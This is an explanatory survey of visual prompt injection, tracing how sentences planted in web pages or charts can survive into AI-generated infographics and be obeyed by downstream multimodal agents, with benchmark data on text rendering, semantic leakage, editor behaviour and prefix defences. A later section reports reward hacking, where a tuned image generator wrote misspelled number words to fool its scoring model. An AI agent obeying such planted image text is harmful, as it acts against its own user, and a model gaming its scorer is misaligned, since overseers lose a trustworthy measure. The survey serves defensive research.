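# Generated images that carry instructions to multimodal AI agents

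## How can a generated image carry an instruction to an AI agent?

Visual prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants an instruction in an image and an AI model that reads the image follows it. The attack targets vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text. If a VLM only answers questions, the worst it can do is give a bad answer. But developers now connect many VLMs to tools, so that the model's output can send mail, fill in a form or click a button. A VLM with such tools is an agent, and a planted instruction can make it take these actions.

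Some of the images that agents read come from other AI systems. An image generator makes a picture from a text request, and an image editor alters an existing one. Suppose a company runs a reporting agent that gathers web pages on a subject each week and writes a summary, which an image generator turns into an infographic. The infographic goes into a shared folder. A few days later, an office agent that can read and send an employee's email opens it to answer the employee's question about the figures. The employee typed only the question, but the agent's input now also includes every sentence on the infographic, whoever first wrote it. The office agent is the downstream agent, meaning the agent that reads an image after another system has made or altered it. The infographic is the carrier of any instruction it contains.

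### From pixels to tokens

A language model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into an embedding, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. All its further processing uses these embeddings, so an image has to be converted into embeddings too. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) describes the usual arrangement as three parts: a visual encoder, a connector and a language model.

The encoder cuts the image into a grid of small square patches, 16 by 16 pixels in the example in *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), and turns each patch into a vector. A transformer, the same type of network that language models use, then mixes information between the patches. After several layers, the vector for a patch in the middle of a word reflects the few dark strokes in that patch, the letters on either side, and the kind of object the word is on. The connector, often a small neural network,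 converts these vectors into visual tokens, which are the same length as the language model's text embeddings.

If the picture yields $N_V$ visual tokens and the typed instruction yields $N_T$ text tokens, the language model receives

$$H^0 = (v_1, \ldots, v_{N_V}, t_1, \ldots, t_{N_T}),$$

a single sequence of $N_V + N_T$ vectors, all of the same length. In practice the picture need not come first. Qwen3.5, a model family from Alibaba, places visual tokens at the point in the text where the image occurs and processes the two jointly, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), with position codes that preserve each visual token's place in the two-dimensional picture.

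The level of detail a model can capture from an image depends on how many tokens it uses to represent it. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 visual tokens. Each token therefore represents a square 56 pixels on a side. Qwen3-VL, an earlier Alibaba model, merges only two-by-two blocks of patches, and *VTCBench* (2025) reports that it uses 784 tokens for an image of the same size, or one for every 32-pixel square. A square of either size can hold several letters of small print.

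A VLM can read text directly from an image's pixels because its developers have trained it to. Some systems first run OCR (optical character recognition, which converts words in an image into typed text) and give the model the transcript, but the model doesn't need this step. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes 30 million OCR training samples that the Qwen team collected, plus roughly 30 million more that it synthesised to cover additional languages. An office agent needs this skill to read the labels on a chart, and the same skill lets it read any other sentence on the page.

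A command's information also spreads across more tokens when the command appears in an image than when it is typed. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) compared commands in typed documents with the same commands in page images by redirecting the command's target and blocking attention inside the model. A typed command's information stayed at its own positions in the sequence, while in the page image, visual tokens elsewhere on the page also carried the command and its target. This makes it harder to remove an instruction by deleting the tokens where its words appear, because the encoder has already mixed some of their content into the surrounding tokens.

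A minority of models have no visual encoder and pass lightly processed image patches straight to the language model. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares the two designs across matched models with up to 44 billion parameters. Its fitted curves predict that encoder-free models will match those with encoders at about $10^{22}$ training operations, compared with the roughly $10^{25}$ used to train a recent flagship model, but will need considerably more to match them at reading text and interpreting screens. If developers adopt the encoder-free design, the same network will process images and typed text from an even earlier stage.

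### Why the sequence has no line between data and orders

When the office agent starts work, its input contains the developer's standing instructions, the employee's question, a record of earlier tool calls and the visual tokens of the infographic. Developers wrap each part in special markers called role tags, which show whether it came from the system, the user or a tool, and they train the model to give each role a different amount of authority. The infographic would normally arrive under the tool tag, as outside material that the model should use but not obey.

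A tag is only more input to the model. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much models rely on tags. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to tell the tags apart. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening, where style outweighed the tags. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with everything in user tags. The measured confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

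Those experiments used typed text, so their percentages are not a reliable guide to how models respond to images. VLMs follow rendered text (words drawn as pixels) less readily than the same words typed. *Render Before Reading* (2026) puts this difference, called the modality gap, at twofold to 300-fold. The gap makes compliance less likely but does not prevent it.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, ask whether a model could ever draw the boundary perfectly from the inside. Imagine a detector that looks at one of the model's internal vectors and guesses whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If the two sources are equally common, the lowest error rate that any such detector can reach is

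$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{trusted}}, P_{\text{untrusted}})\bigr).$$

TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of vectors. It equals 1 when they never overlap and 0 when they have the same distribution, in which case the detector can do no better than chance. Typed words always overlap somewhat at the input, because a word such as "write" gets the same embedding in the developer's instructions as on a stranger's web page. Pant and colleagues compare this to computers that keep programs and data in the same memory, where attackers learned to supply data that the machine would run as a program.

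The argument is less straightforward for images because a visual token comes from the encoder rather than the vocabulary, so a model could plausibly learn to recognise that a given vector came from an image. But that would not tell the model whether to follow instructions in the image. An employee may photograph a whiteboard and ask the agent to carry out the tasks on it, in which case the words in the picture are legitimate instructions. To extend their result beyond raw word embeddings, Pant and colleagues must also assume, without proof, that trusted and untrusted content overlap in the model's deeper layers. The assumption seems reasonable for a model that must accept a user's instructions as either text or images. Their theorem exempts designs that process trusted and untrusted content in separate networks connected only by a tightly constrained interface. An ordinary VLM is not exempt,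 because its image network separates pictures from text regardless of who supplied them, and the network's output enters the same sequence as the text. The theorem concerns only guarantees and gives no estimate of how often an attack will work.

Security engineers have reached much the same view. Databases once had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which data was mistaken for commands, and programmers fixed it by sending the two separately. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful practice but not a hard security boundary. *Agent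 Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes separating instructions from data as an open research problem that extends to images, video and audio. Engineers can keep provenance labels, which record outside the model where each piece of data came from, but the software around the model then has to enforce them.

### Terms and early history

In an indirect prompt injection, someone with no authority over a model's task plants an instruction in material the model reads. A visual prompt injection does this through an image. A picture can mislead a model in two different ways. A typographic attack uses legible words, while an adversarial perturbation uses pixel changes computed to alter the model's output, which people often cannot see. In *Pixels still beat text*, Fort tried both on one photograph, using CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with descriptions. A sticker with the word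 "bird" on a picture of a dog made CLIP classify the dog as a bird. A small computed change to the pixels then changed the answer to "frog", with the sticker still in place.

Anyone with a pen can attempt a typographic attack. This kind of attack also fits most naturally with image generators, because they draw words when a request contains words, whereas someone normally has to compute a perturbation on purpose. A typographic attack isn't always an injection. For example, the word "bird" in an image of a dog is a false label, not an instruction.

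Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though the same papers often cover both. In a jailbreak, the user manipulates the model into producing output that the developer has forbidden. In an injection, a third party misdirects the model against its own user, who may have asked only for a summary. Images can be used for both. *Render Before Reading* cites work in which models answered harmful requests presented as images after refusing them as text, and other work in which words on web pages, photographs and screenshots hijacked agents. Usage of the terms varies, and Ye and colleagues also count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's message imitates a more privileged speaker. Results do not transfer easily between the two because jailbreak tests measure how well a model refuses harmful requests, while many injected instructions ask for something harmless in itself, such as forwarding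 a message, that the user never wanted.

The history begins in March 2021, when *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) analysed individual units inside OpenAI's CLIP model. One unit responded to pictures of a spider, to the comic-book character Spider-Man and to an image of the word "spider". OpenAI's summary, *Multimodal neurons*, explained that written words could therefore mislead the model, and named this the typographic attack, which "requires no more technology than pen and paper". In the best-known example, CLIP mistook an apple bearing a handwritten note that read "iPod" for an iPod, as The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reported. CLIP had no tools and did not follow instructions, so the attack could only make it mislabel an image. The term "prompt injection" followed in 2022, for typed text. In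 February 2023, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) named indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications they had built with GPT-4. They described instructions placed on a public web page for a search to retrieve, sent by email, or contained in text that users copy and paste without noticing them. They also predicted that models able to process images could be attacked through those images, and constructed an example of a prompt hidden in one.

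### Where models read machine-made pictures

Greshake and colleagues had in mind images that an attacker prepares. Four kinds of pipeline now routinely feed generated images to models. They differ in who or what creates the image and in how faithfully it preserves the original wording.

The most familiar case is the production of slides, posters and infographics. *AgentWeave* (2026) describes a typical workflow for generating images. A language model expands the user's short request into a fuller description, and a further call turns that description into a plan of objects, regions and layout. A diffusion model, a common type of image generator, then draws the picture from the plan. Tools for business graphics can add a last step in which a VLM inspects the draft and accepts it or returns it with corrections. A stray sentence in the source material is therefore rewritten twice before the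 picture is drawn, and each rewrite may drop it, shorten it or keep it whole. The VLM that checks the draft also reads whatever the draft contains, and if its verdict triggers publication, it is acting on what it read in the picture.

In "thinking with images", a model that is asked about an image obtains an altered version of it and reads that version before answering, all within the same system. Some systems only crop, zoom or draw boxes. *ETCHR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate image editor, which might trace the route through a maze or mark an object in a crowded scene. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average score across the paper's benchmarks from 55.95 to 60.77, and much larger models gained about as much. Unlike a crop, a redrawn picture can contain words that were not in the original and that nobody wrote. Zhang and colleagues warn that a faulty edit can silently mislead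 the model that reads it, so their system has that model first check whether the edited picture contains the visual information needed to answer the question. If the check fails, the model uses the original. A picture with an unwanted sentence in one corner could still pass this check, because it may contain the needed information as well.

Optical context compression is meant to save money. An agent's history of tool output grows with every step, and the model rereads all of it each time. The same text can take far fewer tokens when it is drawn as an image and shrunk. *TraceLite* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that repair software. It keeps recent tool output as text, redraws older output as compact images and deletes output that has become redundant, which together cut input tokens by 33% on a standard set of programming tasks. *RAGOCR* (Yu, Zhong and Zou, 2026) applies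 the idea to documents retrieved to answer a question, and reports better accuracy than ordinary retrieval with one-eighth of the input tokens.

In these systems, an ordinary program rather than an image generator draws the text, so the image reproduces it letter for letter, but the model cannot always read it. Xiao and colleagues asked a model to transcribe 126 pieces of tool output redrawn as images. Character accuracy stayed above 95% when the image used a quarter of the original tokens and above 90% at a sixth, then fell to 58% at a tenth. Yu and colleagues cite a much better figure for DeepSeek-OCR, a model built for this purpose, which decoded document pages with 97% precision from as few as 100 visual tokens. The difference may be due to specialised training and to the material, since file paths and error logs are harder to guess from context than prose. At moderate compression, a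 sentence that a stranger planted in a file or web page would remain legible. In the TraceLite design, the agent would read it first as typed text and later as part of an image. *Render Before Reading* proposes the same operation, drawing untrusted text as an image, as a defence.

An agent may also come across pictures that other people or companies have published. Whoever runs the agent has no connection to the picture's maker and doesn't know what request produced the picture, which generator drew it or how it has been edited since. As with the web page that Greshake and colleagues describe, a planted instruction can stay in the picture until an agent reads it, and it needs no particular target.

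### Where unwanted text could enter the infographic

The infographic belongs mainly to the production pipeline, and to the published kind as soon as the company posts it outside. Unwanted text has several ways in:

- The web pages. The author of a page, or someone who comments on it, can write a sentence meant for AI readers. The reporting agent might act on the sentence itself. It might also treat it as content and copy it into the summary, which does the reporting agent no harm and passes the problem along.
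- The request to the image generator. A language model turns the summary into a description of the picture. It may carry a stray sentence over, or add wording of its own.
- Pictures used as source material. If the image generator or an image editor works from a chart or photograph on one of the web pages, words in that picture can survive into the infographic without ever having existed as typed text. A filter that inspects only the typed request would miss them.
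- The drawing itself. The image generator may print a phrase that the request meant as a direction about layout, or misspell a sentence until nobody can read it.
- Checking and revision. Comments from the VLM that inspects the draft go back into the next request, and so can anything that it copied from the draft.
- The shared folder. Anyone with permission to change the file can alter the finished infographic or replace it.

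File names, captions and alternative text that accompany an image can also carry instructions, but an agent receives them as typed text, so they belong to the older, non-visual form of the problem. An image can also carry an instruction without an attacker being involved. For example, a poster might ask people to register by Friday, and an agent could take that request as a task.

For a sentence on a web page to end in an email that the employee never wanted, several things have to happen in turn. Roughly,

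$$P(\text{action}) = P(\text{kept in the request}) \times P(\text{drawn legibly} \mid \text{kept}) \times P(\text{read} \mid \text{drawn}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{read}).$$

Each factor depends on the steps before it, so we cannot simply multiply rates from separate experiments on different models. Someone who alters the finished file in the shared folder skips the first two factors. The last factor depends heavily on the office agent's permissions. If the agent can read the infographic but cannot send mail, a planted request to send mail can at most distort its answer.

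## Do image generators and editors pass on the text they are given?

Current image generators usually reproduce the text they are asked to draw, but image editors are less predictable. The best generators almost always print a short text legibly with its wording intact, and they keep most of the content of much longer texts.

Suppose a stranger's sentence is still in the reporting agent's summary when a language model turns the summary into a request for an infographic. The image generator may copy the sentence verbatim, so that the infographic carries it. The generator may instead drop or garble the sentence, which normally ends the attack. Whether or not the words appear, their meaning may also change the rest of the picture. For example, a line mentioning a dog may put a dog next to the chart.

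### How accurately generators draw long text

*TextCanvasBench* (Zhaoqianqian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine generators on the same 1,600 requests for posters, slides, infographics and other pictures full of text. The median request had 240 characters of text to draw, infographics averaged about 1,320, and the longest request had more than 8,000.

Three of their scores, each out of 100, are relevant here. The first measures whether the letters are well formed. The second measures how closely a transcript of all the text in the picture matches the required text, with points deducted for wrong, missing and extra words. The third measures whether the picture preserves the facts and the intended meaning, even if the wording differs. The table gives results for requests written in English.

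| Generator | Letter shapes | Complete text | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 97.7 | 70.8 | 99.0 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 95.5 | 66.1 | 97.0 |
| Qwen-Image (Alibaba) | 84.2 | 39.5 | 61.3 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] (Black Forest Labs, 2024) | 71.0 | 12.8 | 17.1 |

GPT-Image-2 scores 71 for complete text but 99 for meaning, which suggests that most of its errors are small, such as a changed word or a repeated label. An agent could still follow an instruction with such errors, unless they affected something that has to be exact, such as an email address.

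A smaller test more directly addresses whether a generator would keep one particular sentence on a crowded page. Zhaoqianqian and colleagues specified four facts for each of 12 scenes and had five generators draw them amid either 256 or 1,024 characters of text. Of the 192 facts each generator was given in total, GPT-Image-2 kept 189 and Nano Banana Pro kept 191, and the longer text made little difference to either. With the longer text, the share of facts kept fell by 12.6 percentage points for ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro and by 22.9 points for the open-weight model Boogu-Image. Across both lengths, Boogu-Image lost or replaced 81 of its 192 facts.

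Many of these errors are easy to miss because the text remains readable. In one picture, Seedream changed a storage capacity of 2 TB to 2 KB, which a check for misspellings would not catch. Nor would it catch Boogu-Image's error in another picture, where the model printed two requested growth figures correctly but labelled them as inflation.

Qwen-Image nearly matches the leading models on short texts. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports LongText-Bench scores of 0.945 out of 1 for Qwen-Image and about 0.96 for GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, and notes that the texts in that test are under 100 characters long. A one-line instruction would be about that length. FLUX-2-dev, the successor to the FLUX model in the table, printed 98.5% and 93.7% of the requested words on two samples of 100 ordinary requests.

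We should therefore expect a generator to copy faithfully any sentence that enters the request as text to be drawn. Developers train generators to reproduce the requested words, and benchmarks score them on it. The request doesn't mark which caption the company wanted and which one came from a stranger's web page. The amount of text that a request can hold is also growing. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that accepts requests of up to about 1,000 tokens and turns them directly into slides, posters and infographics. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* describes a mode in which GPT-Image-2 searches the web before it draws. Wording from a page that the user never saw could therefore enter the picture.

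Newer models have already replaced some of those tested. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced the latest successor to GPT-Image-2 and reported that people make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools.

These benchmarks measure only how well a generator draws text when it receives the exact wording. In the chain described earlier, the stranger's sentence first has to get through a summary and a rewrite. The best models are very likely to draw the sentence legibly if it is kept, but the benchmarks don't estimate how often that happens.

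### When the meaning of the text changes the picture

A general-purpose generator receives the scene description and the words to be drawn in a single passage, often with only quotation marks to separate them. In their October paper *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that generators often treat the quoted words as part of the description, an effect they call rendered-text semantic leakage. Language models make a similar mistake when they confuse data with instructions.

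To measure it, they split each request into three parts:

- The main visual prompt describes the scene, for example a futuristic city.
- The rendering constraints state where and how the words should appear, for example on a neon sign.
- The rendered text is the wording itself.

If a generator treated the rendered text purely as lettering, changing that text while keeping the other two parts fixed would change only the sign.

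Li and colleagues wrote 60 goals. Half were about particular objects, such as adding a dog or giving someone a red jacket, and half were about the whole image, such as a watercolour style or a beach setting. Each goal appeared only in the rendered text. They phrased each one as a description, as a statement about the image and as an instruction, and placed each phrasing in two scenes, one where the goal was plausible and one where it was less plausible. This produced six images per goal, or 360 for each generator.

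A judge that could read the sign might report a dog only because the sign mentioned one. Li and colleagues therefore hid the words before scoring, so the scores depended on the rest of the picture. They used an OCR program to locate the text and blurred that area. If the program could still read the text, they covered the area with its average colour.

Their normalised leakage score is built on $\mathrm{sim}$, CLIP's rating of how closely a picture matches a text. For rendered text $r$ and masked picture $x$, it is

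$$\mathrm{NSL}(r) = \mathrm{sim}(r, x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j \in B}\mathrm{sim}(r, x_j),$$

where $B$ is a set of comparison pictures with the same scene and the same constraints but different words. There were two for each request, one with a made-up word and one with neutral text. The subtraction is needed because a sentence about the sea would match a beach scene whatever the sign said. A positive score means that the words made the surrounding picture match them more closely.

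The goal-driven score measures more directly whether the dog is there. A VLM answers two questions about whether the goal is visible outside the text, each with a confidence between 0 and 1, and the score is the average. A score above 0.5 counts as leakage. Two of the researchers rated 1,440 of the pictures by hand. By their ratings, 97% of the pictures the score flagged were real leaks, but it flagged only 82% of the leaks they saw, so it probably understates the effect.

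| Generator | Words printed | Normalised score | Average goal-driven score | Goals that leaked in at least one of six images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-2-dev | 55.6% | 0.078 | 0.644 | 95.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 57.3% | 0.069 | 0.535 | 91.7% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 73.7% | 0.061 | 0.379 | 78.3% |
| LongCat | 74.0% | 0.055 | 0.382 | 71.7% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 92.1% | 0.060 | 0.727 | 98.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 94.3% | 0.052 | 0.669 | 98.3% |

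All six generators leaked. The last column is most relevant to someone who can keep trying, since one success in six is enough to count. The average score better reflects what happens with one request, but it is the mean of the judge's confidence, not a frequency.

Nano Banana 2 has the lowest normalised score but the second-highest goal-driven score. The goal-driven score deserves more weight because it correlated better with the human ratings (0.81 against 0.61), and because Li and colleagues found that CLIP similarity shifts with the phrasing of a text even when the goal stays the same.

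The scenes themselves did not suggest the goals, since the goal-driven score never passed 0.5 in comparison pictures that had the same scenes without the relevant words. Some models leaked less than others, but not because they were unable to achieve the goals. When Li and colleagues put the goals directly into the main prompt, the four open-weight generators achieved them 96.9% of the time. Exact numbers of objects leaked less often than the presence of an object, so the generators seem to pick up the subject of a text more readily than its details.

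Li and colleagues describe three patterns of failure, and in all of them the generator draws what the words describe. In over-interpretation, it also prints the words correctly. In misbinding, it leaves them out. In interference, it misspells them or prints only part of them.

The commercial models mostly over-interpret. When leakage was strong, they still rendered the key word normally 92% of the time. The open-weight models did so only 24% of the time, misspelling the word in 43% of cases and omitting it in 34%. In the open-weight models, drawing the scene and drawing the letters appear to compete. FLUX-2-dev's results fit this explanation, because it printed over 90% of the words in ordinary requests but only 56% in the leakage test, where every text described something that could be drawn. The two sets of texts may also differ in other ways.

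For a downstream agent, the words in an image matter more than any leak of their meaning into the scene, because the words can carry an instruction. Better generators increase this risk because they keep the text readable even when its meaning also affects the scene. A leaked object could still mislead an agent that has to describe the picture, and a filter that inspects only the words would miss it. But the texts in this experiment all named visible things. A planted request to forward a message names very little that a generator could draw, so the leakage rates probably overstate how much such a request would alter an infographic.

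### Why rewriting tends to keep quoted text

In prompt enhancement, a language model rewrites the user's request, which can add detail or remove unsuitable content. Of the open-weight generators in the leakage test, FLUX-2-dev and LongCat include prompt enhancement by default, and the developers of Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo recommend it.

Users don't mind if the rewriting model describes a street in different words, but they expect a shop sign to have the exact name they asked for. Developers therefore need the rewriting step to leave quoted text alone, which also preserves a planted sentence if it is in quotation marks. Li and colleagues also tested text that violated content policies, and found that rewriting removed such content much less often from text to be drawn than from direct requests.

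Rewriting can also add to the leakage. Across 120 of these requests, GPT-5.4 repeated words from the quoted text in its own description of the scene 67.5% of the time, and Qwen3-30B 77.5%. Telling Qwen3-30B to ignore the quoted text's meaning lowered its rate to 47.5%, but the resulting pictures improved much less, presumably because the image model still received the quotation and could interpret it.

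Li and colleagues assume an attacker who writes the whole request. The stranger in the infographic example controls only one sentence on a web page and needs the reporting agent to include it in the request. The sentence may never reach an image model if the agent paraphrases the page, but later rewriting steps will probably preserve it if the agent presents it as a quotation or a suggested caption.

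### Masking the meaning while keeping the letters

Li and colleagues tried to separate the two roles of the text inside FLUX-2-dev. This diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over a series of steps, guided by an encoded version of the request. The encoding comes from three layers of a language model, each of which supplies 5,120 numbers per token. The researchers set the numbers from one layer at a time to zero and measured word recall, the share of requested words that OCR found in the picture. Recall fell by 0.19 without the last layer, compared with 0.08 and 0.09 for the other two.

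In the intermediate pictures, the scene's contents appeared before the letters became legible. The scene matched the rendered text most closely at step 20, while the lettering kept improving until about step 30.

Selective semantic masking uses this gap. During the first 20 steps, it suppresses the parts of the encoding that matter most for the rendered text, so the model lays out the scene with less information about what the words mean. It then restores those parts in time for the model to draw the letters.

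On the 120 requests, masking cut the leakage rate from 97.5% to 65.0% and left word recall almost unchanged, at 0.77 against 0.76. But on ordinary requests, word recall fell from 0.985 to 0.950 in one sample and from 0.937 to 0.867 in another, where pictures often contained several separate texts. An infographic also has many separate texts, so its word recall would probably fall by the larger amount. The overall match between picture and request barely changed in either sample.

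Nearly two-thirds of the requests still leaked, and Li and colleagues tested the method on only one model. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so customers of a commercial image service cannot use it. Even a perfect version would not stop visual prompt injection, because the method is designed to keep the requested words legible.

### Words that are already on the picture

When the infographic includes a chart from a web page, the image editor receives any sentence on that chart only as pixels. The editor might copy the sentence, lose it or act on it.

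*Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of test images for this question. Its Typographic Visual Prompt Injection dataset contains 86,000 images for reading tasks and 25,000 for image-to-image tasks. The results are for models that have all since had successors.

In the image-to-image tasks, the editor received a portrait and a typed request to make it look like an old film photograph or to show a full-length figure on a stage. The researchers had printed a short sentence on the portrait with a different instruction, such as to add a hat or glasses. They tested UnCLIP, the design behind OpenAI's DALL-E 2, and IP-Adapter, which lets a picture guide a diffusion model, with three diffusion models.

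The effect was measured with CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to rate how closely the output matches the planted word. Clean portraits scored between 16.3 and 17.4, depending on the editor. With the sentence about a hat, the scores were between 21.9 and 23.6. The effect was less consistent for glasses. The score rose from 17.4 to 22.1 on the FLUX version of IP-Adapter but only from 16.3 to 16.6 on the Stable Diffusion 1.5 version.

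These scores don't measure how many of the people in the pictures ended up wearing hats. Scoring with CLIP is also a problem because CLIP responds to written words, as the typographic attacks on it showed. An output that merely kept the printed word "hat" could score higher without any hat in it. Cheng and colleagues didn't use the kind of text masking that Li and colleagues used, so their scores may reflect both copied text and real changes to the picture. Their example images do show visible changes to the people, including in outputs from two commercial systems they identify as GPT-4 and ByteDance's Dreamina. They report that Midjourney and GPT-4o resisted.

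Cheng and colleagues then tried to defend against this by adding a prefix to the typed request, telling the model to ignore text in the image. Across eight cases, hats and glasses on each of the four editors, the score went up in five and down in three, mostly by less than half a point. This is unsurprising because editors of that generation treat a typed request mainly as a description of the desired picture, so they have no obvious way to carry out an instruction about how to read the input.

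The prefix worked better on VLMs, which can follow such an instruction. In the reading tasks, the model had to answer a question about an object's type, colour, number or size, while a sentence on the image told it to give a fixed reply instead. An attack counted as successful only if the model gave exactly that reply. When the reply was "unknown", the prefix changed the attack success rate as follows:

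| Model | Without the prefix | With the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 4.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 91.7% | 43.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-72B | 55.5% | 8.2% |

Several smaller models almost never obeyed the printed sentence, with or without the prefix, even though they could read it. When Cheng and colleagues asked them to output the instruction in the image, they often did so correctly.

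Even where the prefix works, it suits only tasks that don't require reading text in the image. A model can name the largest object in a photograph without reading anything. The office agent has to read the infographic's labels to answer a question about its figures, so it couldn't answer if told to ignore all text.

### What newer editors do with text

Some newer editors are designed to follow writing on the image. Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VibeEdit*, adapted Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit so that users can, for example, circle a chair and write a colour next to it without typing a request. They trained the editor on 1.55 million pairs of pictures to follow these notes and remove them from the result. On 419 test cases, many with several similar objects, it scored 79.9 out of 100, while the best editor working from detailed typed instructions scored 67.4.

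When an editor of this kind follows an instruction written on a picture, it also removes the text. A downstream agent would then find no text to obey, and a reviewer would find no trace of why the picture had changed. VibeEdit's image-drawing component receives the user's marks separately from the original photograph, so it has some basis for telling them apart. The component that interprets the request receives the two merged, so a sign in the photograph could look much like a note from the user. The software has a record of which marks the user made, but it has no such record for writing that was already on a picture from elsewhere.

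Other editors damage text that they should leave alone. Li and Ye (2026), in *Edit Fidelity Field*, asked a 2025 version of Qwen-Image-Edit to change one piece of text in each of 50 scenes, including street photographs, app screenshots and receipts. The editor altered 94% of the other text regions. When asked to change a word on the main sign of a motorway gantry, it also erased a smaller sign.

For the 94% figure, Li and Ye counted a region as altered if OCR read it differently or if its pixels had changed by more than a set amount. A slight shift in colour or sharpness can exceed that amount, so a planted sentence could count as altered and still be readable. The editor redraws the whole image even when asked to change one word, which may also disturb a computed pixel pattern.

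*InternVL-U* (2026) reports misspellings, distorted letters and broken lines when general-purpose editors write new text. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) says the model will follow instructions more reliably over several rounds of editing and better preserve the subjects of reference photos. If these improvements extend to lettering, fewer planted instructions will be lost to such errors.

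Li and Ye's remedy uses OCR to find all the text in the original, lets the editor redraw the picture, and then copies the original pixels back over every text region the user did not ask to change. This reduced the share of altered regions from 94% to 25%, but the requested new text was found in only 60% of cases, down from 84%. The method protects any text the OCR program detects, so it would also preserve a sentence that a stranger had put on a borrowed chart.

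## What happens when images are optimised to please a model that looks at them?

An image can mislead the agent that reads it even when nobody has planted anything in it. Developers often tune image generators using scores that another model gives the images. The tuning favours whatever raises the score, including features that the scoring model misreads. A seller can similarly have an image editor revise a single photograph until a model prefers it.

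### How a generator learns from scores

A diffusion model first learns from a large collection of captioned pictures. Developers can then use reinforcement learning to push it towards pictures that score well. They repeat three steps many times:

1. The generator draws a batch of pictures from a set of requests.
2. A scorer rates each picture. It may be a VLM, an object detector, or a model trained to predict which of two pictures people would prefer.
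3. The training program adjusts the generator so that pictures like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat each step of noise removal as a decision. If $c$ is the request, $x_T$ the initial noise, $x_0$ the finished picture and $r$ its score, they adjust the generator's weights $\theta$ in the direction

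$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\, r(x_0, c)\Bigr].$$

The gradient inside the sum gives the change in weights that would make a drawing step more likely, and the score scales that change. The formula does not account for why a picture scored well.

In Black and colleagues' main experiment with a vision-language model, LLaVA described each picture that Stable Diffusion generated, and the score measured how closely the description matched the request. Before training, Stable Diffusion failed every time at some requests, such as a dolphin riding a bike. After training, its pictures matched the requests much better, but they also came to look like cartoons, which nobody had asked for. The researchers suggest that cartoons of animals doing such things may be more common than realistic pictures, or that LLaVA may recognise simple drawings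 more easily.

### A generator that wrote the number down

Black and colleagues also trained the generator on requests for a given number of animals. It began to write text that resembled the number instead of drawing the right number of animals. One picture shows eight turtles under the letters "sixx ttutttas", which LLaVA read as six.

Nobody designed this typographic attack. Presumably a few early pictures happened to contain shapes like letters and scored slightly better, so each round of training made such shapes more common. Black and colleagues report the case as an example and give no rate, so we know that the failure can happen but not how often it does. Both models are also now old.

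Researchers call this reward hacking. *GARDO* (2025) gives a formal definition. Let $R$ be the quality that developers really want, $\tilde{R}$ the score they use in its place, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the generator before tuning. Reward hacking occurs if some generator $\pi$ that achieves the highest possible average $\tilde{R}$ has

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R),$$

where $J$ is the average over the generator's pictures. In other words, the tuned generator has the best score and is worse than the one the developers started with.

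A common safeguard subtracts from the score a penalty that grows as the generator's output moves away from the original generator's. Black and colleagues cite work suggesting that this may achieve no more than stopping the training early. They stopped early, judging by eye which version was the last before the pictures deteriorated.

*GARDO* also reports a generator that exploited a reward for OCR-readable text in a way that made its pictures worse. Such rewards are one reason generators have become good at rendering text.

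### Flaws that the scorers miss

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, January 2026) compared the effects of different rewards on the same generator, Janus-Pro. A reward for human preference produced vivid, oversaturated pictures that matched the request less well. Rewards for including the requested objects produced plain, less attractive scenes with those objects in the middle. Combining the two kinds of reward only partly fixed these problems.

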